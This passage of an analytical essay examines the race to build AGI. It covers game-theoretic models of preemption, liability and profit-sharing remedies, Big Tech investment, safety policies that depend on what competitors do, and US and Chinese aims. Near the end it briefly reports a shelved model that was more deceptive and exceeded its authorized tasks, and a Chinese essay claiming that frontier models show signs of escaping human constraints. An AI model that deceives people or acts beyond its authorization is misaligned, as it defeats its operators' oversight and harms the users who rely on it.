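Since the problem arises because leader and follower suffer the same loss, one remedy is to impose an additional loss on the leader alone. In Tan's model, a regulator makes whoever deploys an unsafe AGI liable for a further sum. If the follower gets nothing, this sum has to be at least 2D, where D is the loss each player suffers. The leader's own loss doesn't affect its choice between first and second place, so the liability has to cover the losses of both players.

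With a shared loss of 200, a liability of 400 raises the preemption threshold from 14 to 186, the point at which deployment is worthwhile for the two players combined. A liability of 200 would raise it to 100, the survival threshold without liability. Smaller liabilities raise the preemption threshold proportionally less.

Because nobody can collect damages after human extinction, Tan wants the leader to hand over the money before deployment, through an escrow account or a catastrophe bond. The leader would forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. This is a better idea than the formula behind it implies, because under the formula, the leader loses the money only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, which happens 30% of the time in the example. If forfeiture is certain, a deposit of 120 deters as much as a 30% chance of losing 400.

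As Tan accepts, no company or state could deposit a large fraction of the cost of global ruin. Liability is more practical for severe but survivable accidents, such as the failure of a power grid. Even then, a leader who expects to dominate the world might think the deposit worth paying. Much would also depend on the certifier, since a company with a mistaken certificate loses nothing.

The other remedy is to make second place more attractive. Tan suggests a windfall clause, an advance commitment to share the profits of AGI. For this to work, the follower's share has to reach (1 − p)D/(I + 2(1 − p)D), which is 46% for a shared loss of 200 and 48% for a loss of 400. An equal split removes any reason to go first, since the leader pays the cost of deploying and gets no more than the follower.

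Sharing the prize would mean giving up much of the advantage of winning, and it is hard to see who would enforce it. In the model, AGI gives the winner near-total dominance over the loser, so a winning country could ignore a treaty it had signed when it was weaker. Prize-sharing looks most credible between companies under the same courts, where the prize is money, and least credible between states, the contest Tan mainly has in mind.

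Kapelko objects that both remedies need an authority with power over all the competitors, and no world government exists. Kapelko instead proposes a voluntary broker that would pair AI developers who want to share chips or data, charge them a fee and spend the money on safety research. Developers would join because cooperation is worth more to them than the fee. But cooperation also speeds up their work. Kapelko's proof that the suicide region eventually closes requires the safety research to add little to AI capabilities, and a good deal of real safety research improves both safety and capabilities. If the research adds too much to capabilities, the problem gets worse as the broker arranges more deals.

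### Would waiting really gain nothing?

Tan's result is correct when comparing going first with going second if somebody deploys at that moment, whereas Pindyck's factory owner compared building now with building later. Tan's model does include the benefit of delay, since the chance of safety rises with time spent on safety research, but the preemption threshold uses the same chance for the leader and the follower. Tan leaves for future work the question of how much the option to wait is worth.

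That value can be large. Suppose both players could hold off for a few years, and that safety research would raise the chance of a safe AGI from 0.7 to 0.9. With a shared loss of 400, a player who goes first today expects −50, while one who waits and is then certain to come second expects 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 400 = −35.5. With a loss of 200, going first today is better, with an expected payoff of 10 compared with −15.5 for waiting. The two choices are equal at a shared loss of about 328 (ignoring interest). The size of the disaster therefore matters when waiting makes it less likely, but only if the rival waits too, because the extra years of safety research are lost if the rival deploys next month.

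The near-zero prize for second place also adds to the incentive to go first. Raising it from 5 to 40 in the original example cuts the gain from going first from 66.5 to 42. Going first is still the better choice if deployment costs nothing, but a deployment cost of 50 would now be enough to deter it. *Against racing to AGI* argues that supporters of racing overestimate what the winner would gain for itself. Political leaders often talk as if second place were worth nothing. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes Donald Trump's remark in July that "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period".

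### What the rival does by default

The most important assumption is that the rival will deploy anyway, and a RAND model shows what happens without it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects precautions. The first to reach AGI receives a payoff of A and the second receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. The two countries incur a shared cost, c, unless both choose the baseline pace.

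With A at 100, B at 5 and x at 0.2, a country can expect these payoffs:

| Its own choice | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 52.5 | 24 − c |
| Accelerate | 81 − c | 52.5 − c |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating is better by 28.5 however large the shared cost is, because that cost is the same either way and cancels out, as in Tan's model. If the rival holds back, accelerating still gains 28.5 from better odds, but it also creates a danger that wasn't there before. Mutual restraint is therefore stable if c exceeds 28.5, or in general (0.5 − x)(A − B).

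When the shared risk is below a certain level, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Above that level, they are in a coordination game, where restraint is possible but not guaranteed. Both holding back and both accelerating are stable outcomes, but each country does better if both hold back.

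Tan replies, fairly, that the RAND model describes a decision made before the race begins, whereas the players in his model are already racing and take the rival's acceleration as given. Both models imply the same advice for a country whose rival is certain to accelerate, but they differ on whether to expect such a rival.

Governments are rarely certain what a rival will do. If the rival holds back with probability q, and c is the shared loss from a catastrophe, the RAND payoffs make restraint the better choice when q × c exceeds 28.5. A country therefore needs to be at least 71% confident that its rival will hold back if the loss is 40, but only about 7% confident if the loss is 400. Tan's claim that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference holds when the chance of restraint is zero, and it weakens quickly as that chance rises. Someone who believes that AGI could kill everyone, and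 who gives the rival even a modest chance of holding back, should find the case for racing much weaker than Tan's model implies.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion by starting from the beliefs that usually motivate a race to superintelligence, which are that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put survival first. They argue that these same beliefs imply that racing raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. They call the situation a trust dilemma because each side would prefer to cooperate if it could count on the other. Building or verifying that trust is a separate and difficult problem.

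Both formal models also assume that one reckless player is as dangerous as two, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation of their work. Suppose instead that the shared expected damage is 40 if one country accelerates and 80 if both do. The second country to accelerate would gain 28.5 from better odds but bring another 40 of expected damage on itself, so it should hold back even while its rival races. Gan's model of three AI companies, in which each company's research adds its own danger, is closer to this case. Assuming that each developer adds danger seems more realistic for accidents inside separate laboratories. The original assumption may be closer to the truth for a single AI that escapes and spreads everywhere, whoever built it.

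AGI probably won't arrive in a single round, so Abraham and colleagues extend their model to let countries also earn something from ordinary AI progress in every round until AGI appears. Suppose the shared cost is 20, too low to make restraint stable in the one-round game, and each country picks a pace and keeps to it. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint becomes stable when the slower pace earns at least 0.9 more per round than accelerating would. If the chance is 50%, the slower pace has to earn at least 8.5 more. Profits from careful development can therefore hold back a race while AGI looks distant, but they become less effective as it gets closer.

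The effect reverses if speed is more profitable before AGI arrives. If accelerating earns an extra 5 per round, restraint is stable only if the shared cost exceeds 73.5 when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, compared with 33.5 when the chance is 50%. A developer in that position would go fast for years before AGI was close, even if it did not fear that a rival would get there first.

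## Do rivals, or customers, drive developers' spending and release decisions?

A company would buy more chips whether it feared a rival or had many customer orders to fill, so the size of its budget can't show why it is spending. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally of the companies' own reports. Most of the money goes to data centers and the equipment inside them.

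| Company | Spending, third quarter of 2026 | Change in a year | Plan for 2026 as of January | Plan for 2026 as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | +114% | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about +30% | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

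Microsoft's figure for the quarter comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), and its growth rate is calculated from the other numbers. The four companies' combined spending plans for the year rose from about $640 billion in January to $720–740 billion in October. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' total will probably reach $1 trillion.

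Nvidia's sales have grown at roughly the same rate as its customers' budgets. On November 17 the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double the figure a year earlier, with about 93% coming from data centers. Sales and budgets shouldn't match exactly, because Nvidia has many other buyers, Google and Amazon also design their own chips, and some of the budgeted money pays for buildings. The customers are clearly spending what they say they are, but Nvidia's sales can't show why they are buying.

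The spending has used up most of the companies' spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, according to Fitzgerald. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Google also has $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of leases and other obligations. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, notes that some of these commitments extend past 2031. A company that signs such contracts gives up much of the option value of waiting, so it must either be confident of customer demand or think that waiting would be worse.

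### What executives say about underinvesting

In July 2024 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, told investors that for his company the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater" than the risk of overinvesting. In September 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told the *Access* podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that spending too little was the greater risk, because superintelligence might arrive sooner than a cautious company had planned for.

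Executives were still making the argument in October 2026. Ruth Porat, the president of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said, "By the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*). Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told analysts that it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, "but that's not the world that we live in".

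A company with no rivals could make such remarks too, though many people read them as admissions of racing. Suppose a monopolist can build a data center for $1 billion that will earn $4 billion if customers fill it and nothing if they don't. Building is worthwhile whenever the chance of filling it is above 25%. The monopolist should therefore keep adding data centers until the last one has almost a 75% chance of standing empty, and its chief executive could truthfully call underinvesting the greater risk. Porat's point about being too late would also apply to this company, since data centers take a long time to build with or without rivals.

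Executives also have to justify the spending to shareholders, and they will call it prudent whatever the real reason for it. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, and Amazon's fell roughly 7% after its own. Announcing a huge budget might also discourage competitors, and a statement made for that purpose is poor evidence of what the speaker believes.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has stressed the opposite danger. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying in February 2026 that if the company's growth forecast is off by just a year, "then you go bankrupt". Anthropic faces at least as much competition as Google does, but it has no advertising business to pay for a mistake. The risk an executive emphasizes may depend more on the company's finances than on its fear of rivals.

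It is also hard to learn much from what executives leave out. Fitzgerald counts mentions of superintelligence on each company's earnings call, and found none on Amazon's or Google's in October. But according to Statementdog's *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of Alphabet's July call, the company allocates compute to AGI development first, then to Search, YouTube and its cloud business. If the summary is accurate, Google was putting research ahead of paying customers when it couldn't serve them all. That would be better evidence of a race than any remark about underinvestment, though research also produces the models that Google will sell next year.

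### How much investment is too much?

Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul tries to measure the effect of rivalry in *The AI investment race* (2026), a July working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. The paper models companies competing over time for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue.

A company that invests more in such a market gains both by creating new value, such as services that nobody could buy before, and by taking market share from competitors. Suppose an investment of $10 billion creates $6 billion of new value and takes $7 billion from competitors. The company gains $3 billion, so it goes ahead, but society loses $4 billion because the $7 billion only changed hands. Every competitor has the same incentive, so together they build more than the new value justifies.

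Rungcharoenkitkul sets the model's numbers using company accounts and disclosed AI deals. In the conservative baseline, investment is about 1.5 times the socially efficient level. It rises to about three times the efficient level when demand is less elastic, meaning that customers don't buy much more when the price falls. Extra computing capacity then has few new uses, and a company that builds it gains mostly by taking sales from competitors.

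If investment is 1.5 times the efficient level, a third of it is excess, and if it is three times that level, two-thirds is. Those shares of the four large technology companies' planned 2026 spending would be very roughly $240 billion and $490 billion.

The model compares actual investment with what would be best for society, so neither figure measures how much companies spend out of fear of each other. A company without rivals would usually build less than the socially best amount, because scarcity keeps its prices up. In the simplest textbook case, with a straight-line demand curve and constant costs, a monopolist supplies half the efficient amount. If the efficient level were 100, racing companies might build 150 and a monopolist only 50. Competition would then account for 100 units of investment, half of which society would want.

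The estimate also assumes a winner-take-most market. The accounts and deals help determine how large the excess would be in such a market, but they can't show that companies are competing in one. If several developers can be profitable at the same time, as cloud providers have been, less market share is at stake and the excess should be smaller.

Financing makes the excess more dangerous. Companies that rush to commit early for a head start make a bust more likely in Rungcharoenkitkul's model, and larger booms end in deeper busts. AI chips are specialized, so a company forced to sell them quickly must sell mostly to other AI companies, which are probably in trouble for the same reason. The price collapses, and losses are larger when companies have borrowed more. For example, if a company borrows $80 to buy $100 of chips and a forced sale brings in $40, its lenders lose $40, whereas they would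 lose nothing if it had borrowed only $30.

Some of the financing is circular. A chipmaker or cloud company buys a stake in an AI developer, which spends the money on the investor's chips or computing services. The investor reports higher sales, but no money has come in from outside the industry. If the developer fails, the investor loses both a customer and its stake, and may then be unable to pay others. In the paper's network analysis, trouble at one company can spread along such links, more easily when the network is concentrated. The boom is sustained only if there is a strong rise in what AI can produce.

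*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a BIS bulletin from January, describes a shift by companies from cash flows to debt. Free cash flow has fallen since then, which will have added to their need for outside money. In a separate report in June, the BIS warned that intense competition could lead companies to over-commit. Fortune (2026) explains that in the report's modeling, the industry's total payoff minus its investment costs shrinks as competition raises spending, and could become negative if things go badly.

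Rungcharoenkitkul's paper cites the American canal mania of the 1830s and the British railway mania of the 1840s as precedents, according to Central Banking's *Race for investment could turn AI boom into bust*. People used the canals and railways afterwards, which helps explain why others are less worried by the same facts. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, agrees that investment is running far ahead of revenue but argues that this is neither unusual nor necessarily irrational.

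### The case that demand is real

The cloud companies explain their budgets more simply, saying they can't keep up with demand from customers. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year, to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew 48%. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts in October. Microsoft lowered its spending plan for the year by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

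In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) described Google as "supply constrained" in July. Existing cloud customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%, and the company had a $514 billion backlog of cloud orders. Its models were processing about 22 billion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per minute for outside developers, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier.

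By a rough calculation, Google's spending isn't wildly out of line with this growth. About 65% of its infrastructure investment in the third quarter bought servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went to data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. If the buildings last 20 years on average, a full year of investment at the third quarter's pace would add about $6.5 billion to Google's costs in each later quarter. Over the past year, Google Cloud's quarterly operating income rose by $7.5 billion, even after the cost of the equipment already in use. Another increase of that size would cover the new investment. But it wouldn't be enough if the chips became obsolete after three years instead of six, because the added cost would then be about $12 billion a quarter.

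Falling prices also bear on the BIS estimate. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling about 13-fold a year. Revenue has grown anyway, so customers must be buying far more AI, or much better AI, as it gets cheaper. This suggests demand is fairly elastic, and that if companies are overinvesting, the excess is closer to 1.5 times than to three. But competition is probably one reason prices have fallen so fast, since a monopolist could have kept more of the savings as profit.

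Strong cloud sales don't prove that customers, rather than rivals, drive spending, because some of the largest buyers of computing power are themselves competing to build frontier AI. When Anthropic rents computing power from Google, Google counts the rental as customer demand, but Anthropic may be renting it to keep up with OpenAI or with Google itself. If the developers stopped racing, cloud companies would lose some of their orders. Cloud revenue therefore doesn't necessarily show that anyone outside the AI industry wants what the developers are building.

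Evidence from ordinary businesses is less encouraging than the cloud figures. In the consulting firm McKinsey's August survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, and that share hadn't risen. Perhaps the benefits are slow to appear, or a small number of heavy users account for most of the growth. Nearly 500 of Google's cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in a year. Some businesses may also be buying AI because their own competitors are. Developers still earn revenue from these businesses, but the businesses could stop paying if AI never raises their profits. Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, reports that the investment bank Jefferies considers massive destruction of American capital the most likely outcome of the boom.

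The demand explanation fits Meta least well. Meta (2026) reported that revenue grew 26% in the third quarter while costs grew 68%, and its operating margin fell from 40% to 20%. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) shows that legal settlements account for some of that. But Meta also told investors that its new AI model, Muse, needs a great deal of computing power to run and will become profitable only once it is over ten times more efficient and its sources of revenue have grown. Zuckerberg says the investments are "paying off", but much of the return is still a forecast, and Meta is building for customers it does not yet have.

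Google has a search business to protect. Search revenue growth slowed from 17% in the second quarter to 12% in the third, and Chittum describes investors' fears that AI will take business away from search. Pichai replies that AI is making people search more. A company whose customers might leave for a rival's chatbot has to spend on AI to keep them, so it is hard to say whether rivals or customers are driving the spending. This is ordinary competition, and it doesn't require anyone to believe in a prize for reaching AGI first.

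### Safety rules that depend on competitors

A race might distort developers' release decisions as well as their spending. The race models predict that developers will release systems earlier and with fewer precautions. Developers have considered this, since several of their safety policies permit weaker protection if competitors don't take similar precautions.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the competitor did and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in February 2025, says more broadly that some precautions do little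 good unless the whole industry takes them, and that Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether others do the same, but it has no similar list of conditions.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise not to train more capable models unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to keep such commitments alone while competitors went ahead. The new policy separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it recommended for the whole industry.

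A reasonable argument for these clauses is that one company's refusal to sell a dangerous capability protects few people if anyone who wants it can already get it. Tan's model of preemption relies on the same logic, and both arguments are weaker if every careless system adds its own danger.

OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the competitor keeps it from becoming the least careful developer, but doesn't stop standards from falling. Suppose five companies start with safeguards at level 10, and all but one have this clause. If the company without it drops to level 3, the others may all drop to just above 3, provided they judge that doing so would barely raise the overall risk.

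Such a clause shows that a company foresaw the pressure, not that it gave in to it. Evidence that companies have actually rushed comes mostly from journalists. *The Washington Post* reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of its GPT-4o model into a single week to meet a May launch date. The model launched the day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff but denied cutting corners.

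In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to examine new models, compared with months for earlier ones. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the company's testing and linked the change to pressure to release models quickly and keep a competitive edge. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

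These reports are good evidence that testing became shorter, but weaker evidence that rivals were the reason, since impatient customers and investors also create deadlines. They can't show whether the shorter testing missed anything dangerous. The laboratory games add only weak evidence that rivalry has this effect on testing.

### Releases that developers stopped

Competition doesn't always decide whether a model is released. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developer intends. According to Reuters, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within its authorized tasks. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November,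 OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

OpenAI held the model back, so it could tolerate losing a few weeks to Google or Anthropic. But the decision may not have hurt it much. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited two months at most. OpenAI had a commercial reason as well as a safety reason to hold the model back, because businesses won't want an AI agent that deceives them and exceeds its authority. A harder test would be a model that customers badly wanted and that mainly endangered other people.

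Anthropic came closer to that test in April 2026, when it withheld its Mythos model from the public. The model had found a dangerous number of previously unknown software security flaws, according to *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Many people would have paid for that ability, and most of the harm would have fallen on others. CNAS also points out that such safeguards are discretionary, so a company under more pressure could decide differently.

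Customers affect safety in other ways, for better or worse depending on who they are. CNAS expects governments and large businesses to be relatively cautious buyers, because a failure would hurt them directly. Consumers often can't judge how safe a product is, and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. A developer that uses a model only internally has no outside customers to satisfy, and governments find it hard to see what the model is doing. This case matters most for a race to AGI, where a company's most valuable use for a strong model may be helping to build the next one.

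Experts generally take the danger of competition seriously. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing one another's reasoning. In late 2025, 272 experts rated the severity of 24 risks on a scale from 1 to 5. Competitive dynamics, meaning an AI race that makes unsafe releases more likely, tied with dangerous AI capabilities for the highest average score, 3.49. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competition would cause a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. With practical precautions, their estimate fell to between 5% and 10%.

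The study's definition of "catastrophe" includes more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is less than half of what four companies invested in a single quarter. An expert who expected only a stock market crash could therefore have given a high answer. The question also described competition as something that makes unsafe releases more likely, so the answers can't confirm that it does. The percentages are best used as summaries of what experts believe, which is how Saeri and colleagues present them.

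### What rivalry explains

The four companies' spending plans rose together between January and July 2026. Rivalry could explain this, but so could a surge in orders that all four saw. One way to tell which is to find a company that changed its plans for its own reasons and see whether the others followed. Microsoft's October cut fits because it came from late deliveries, but it was only 3% of the company's plan, and the others had no time to react. Meta had already reported its results, and Google and Amazon reported theirs within about a day of Microsoft.

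The evidence so far suggests that customer demand can explain much of the spending by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as long as the AI developers among their customers keep paying. Rivalry probably has more influence on when companies commit and how they divide their compute between research and customers. Meta's spending is the hardest to explain by current sales. Zuckerberg's stated reason for it, the fear of being unprepared when superintelligence arrives, is close to the motive assumed in race models. This evidence doesn't show what percentage of investment would vanish without competitors. The BIS figure of one-third estimates the waste in a race, and the race itself is an assumption of the model.

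Competitive pressure has probably shortened some safety tests before release, and Anthropic has openly given competitors' behavior as a reason for changing its safety policy. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back models in 2026 while their rivals kept going, so companies overstate their case when they say competition leaves them no choice.

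## Are the United States and China racing toward the same goal?

American executives and officials who argue against slowing AI down usually name China as the rival. In September 2026, Dario Amodei asked AI companies to slow development, then told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused, according to Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper. If China's government mainly wants to use AI in factories and hospitals, the United States may have no rival in a race to AGI, at least until China responds to the American effort.

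### Five races

RAND researchers Kahl and Mitre count five races in *Foreign Affairs*. A shorter version of their article, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describes four things that the United States and China compete for and a fifth that both should avoid, a collapse of safety standards. Only some of the five are strictly races, in which a side gains by arriving first.

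| Race | What a country wants from it | Does it matter who is first? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching AGI | The economic and military power that AGI could bring | A great deal, if the leader can stop others from catching up |
| Economic adoption | Higher productivity | Not much, since a late adopter still becomes more productive |
| The global AI market | Other countries using its chips, models and standards | Often, because customers are slow to switch |
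| Military and intelligence use | Better information and faster decisions | Yes, but only once the AI works in the field |
| Safety standards | No race to the bottom | The side that cuts corners fastest makes both less safe |

A country can lead in one AI race and trail in another. Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in the race to AGI and a weaker position in the others. China installs more industrial robots than any other country, and its government sees automation as an answer to an aging workforce. On the race for the global market, Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." A country with cheap, reliable models could win by that measure without building AGI.

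In the military race, a lead of a few months at the frontier may never give the armed forces an advantage. In the Asia Society essay *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin notes that certifying a model for classified American military work can take more than 12 months. The United States reportedly planned its operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old.

The first country to reach AGI would collect its benefits over many years and suffer AI accidents during that time. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a slower country could therefore overtake it. Suppose AI brings each of two countries 10 units of benefit a year, but the leader loses 4 a year to accidents and a more careful follower loses 2. If the follower starts two years later, its total net benefit matches the leader's eight years after the leader started.

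### What American officials want

The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and the plan names China as the competitor. Most of its proposals concern building data centers, spreading AI through the economy and government, and exporting American technology. As written, the plan is mainly about races other than the one to build AGI, though faster construction and looser rules also help companies trying to build AGI.

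By September 2026, officials were speaking more as if one race decided everything. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). Bessent seems to have had more than one race in mind. He told Congress that Anthropic's Mythos model was a step toward AGI and that America needed more open-source models to push back against Chinese ones (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026).

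American policy has been less absolute than these remarks. Trump has announced that American companies can sell certain chips to China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged this after Trump met the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, in May 2026, but added that the United States had to keep its cutting-edge advantages, according to Fudan University in Shanghai. In November, Bessent described a US–China dialogue on "super intelligence" that covers model testing and serious incidents but includes no commitment to slow down, ChinaTechNews reported in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). A government that believed nothing else mattered would be unlikely to sell its rival advanced chips. The remarks are better evidence of how officials argue against limits at home than of a settled plan to reach AGI first.

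### What Chinese officials want

China's main AI policy is AI Plus, which the State Council, the country's cabinet, set out in August 2025. It calls for new smart devices and AI agents to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030, in fields that include science, industry, consumer services and government. Its targets are for the use of AI, and it sets no date for AGI. How demanding the targets are depends heavily on what officials count as use.

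Chinese spending also looks small for a country trying to reach AGI quickly. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to invest 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, over three years, and later talked of spending more. Amazon invested more than that in the third quarter of 2026. Graylin describes China's data-center construction as a fraction of America's, and adds that Beijing has restricted its own companies' access to chips. After Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, the Chinese government made companies get approval to buy it, and remarks by the US commerce secretary suggested that none had been sold. A government desperate to reach AGI next year would have taken the chips, so Beijing may expect a long contest and be limiting purchases to build up its own chipmakers.

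Chinese leaders have talked about losing control of AI. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures "to forestall loss of control", and in January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition among countries". MIRI, an American nonprofit that works on the dangers of superintelligence, collected both remarks in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). It was looking for hopeful statements, so the collection can't show how often Chinese leaders say the opposite.

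The starkest warning came in November, in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 also warns that AI could develop unexpected goals during an intelligence explosion and might even threaten human survival, and that no country could contain such risks alone.

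Yet 青原 doesn't propose slowing down. The essay's remedies include red lines, early-warning systems and better monitoring, so that risk control keeps up with the technology while industry has room to experiment. 青原 would start cooperation on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health. The essay also blames "certain countries", plainly meaning the United States, for destroying trust through export controls and exclusive clubs.

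Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, though, and the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also refer more loosely to a burst of progress. The essay is good evidence that people can now discuss the danger openly within the Party, but weak evidence that Beijing would slow down at all because of it.

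Other Chinese commentators treat American talk of slowing down as a trick. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst whom Qi interviewed, said of American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings an excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming lead. This suspicion has some basis, because when Amodei called for a slowdown, he also asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, written for the British think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argues that people should take Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become a pretext for entrenching American labs or escalating the rivalry.

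### Could China be racing for AGI anyway?

The best argument that the two countries are racing toward the same goal starts with Chinese companies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba said in 2025 that it was aiming for superintelligence. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, "a very plain idea". Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance noted in its *2025 Annual Overview & Action Recommendations* (2025) that Chinese researchers are also exploring several technical routes to AGI.

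Leading developers in both countries want AGI, and both governments have plans for adopting AI. People who contrast an American race to AGI with Chinese adoption often exaggerate the difference by comparing American companies with the Chinese government. The two goals also overlap in practice, since the same chips and engineers can serve both and sales to factories can pay for research.

China's low spending may reflect a shortage of chips more than a lack of ambition. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, leaves open whether China follows its different strategy "by choice or by necessity". Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the strategy to both industry constraints and government policy. If necessity is the larger reason, China could speed up once it has more chips.

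Policy documents can't rule out a secret program, because a government wouldn't announce one. But such a program would still need many chips, a lot of electricity and some of the country's best researchers. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their physicists had stopped publishing papers on fission. China's leading labs still publish detailed papers and release many of their models, which makes it less likely that they are hiding their best work but doesn't rule out a separate state project. Governments can also miss work that isn't secret. According to Graylin, neither the American nor the Chinese government had much idea of DeepSeek's advances before January 2025.

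That last example also supports the opposite case, since a government directing a national sprint should have known. Graylin describes Chinese AI as a fierce commercial market whose companies compete mainly with one another. They released their models for business reasons, such as attracting cloud customers or research talent, not as part of a central strategy. Sheehan is also skeptical of Alibaba's goal, which he called "grandiose" in NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025), and said the company's real business was cloud services.

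Chinese companies may also be pursuing a different goal. jacquesthibs has the impression that they take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. An expert whom China Daily interviewed for *Superintelligence development* made a similar distinction, describing AGI as a tool with broad uses and superintelligence as a lifelike entity that would be harder to control. Someone who expects AGI to be a very good tool has much less reason to fear coming second than one who expects it to bring permanent dominance.

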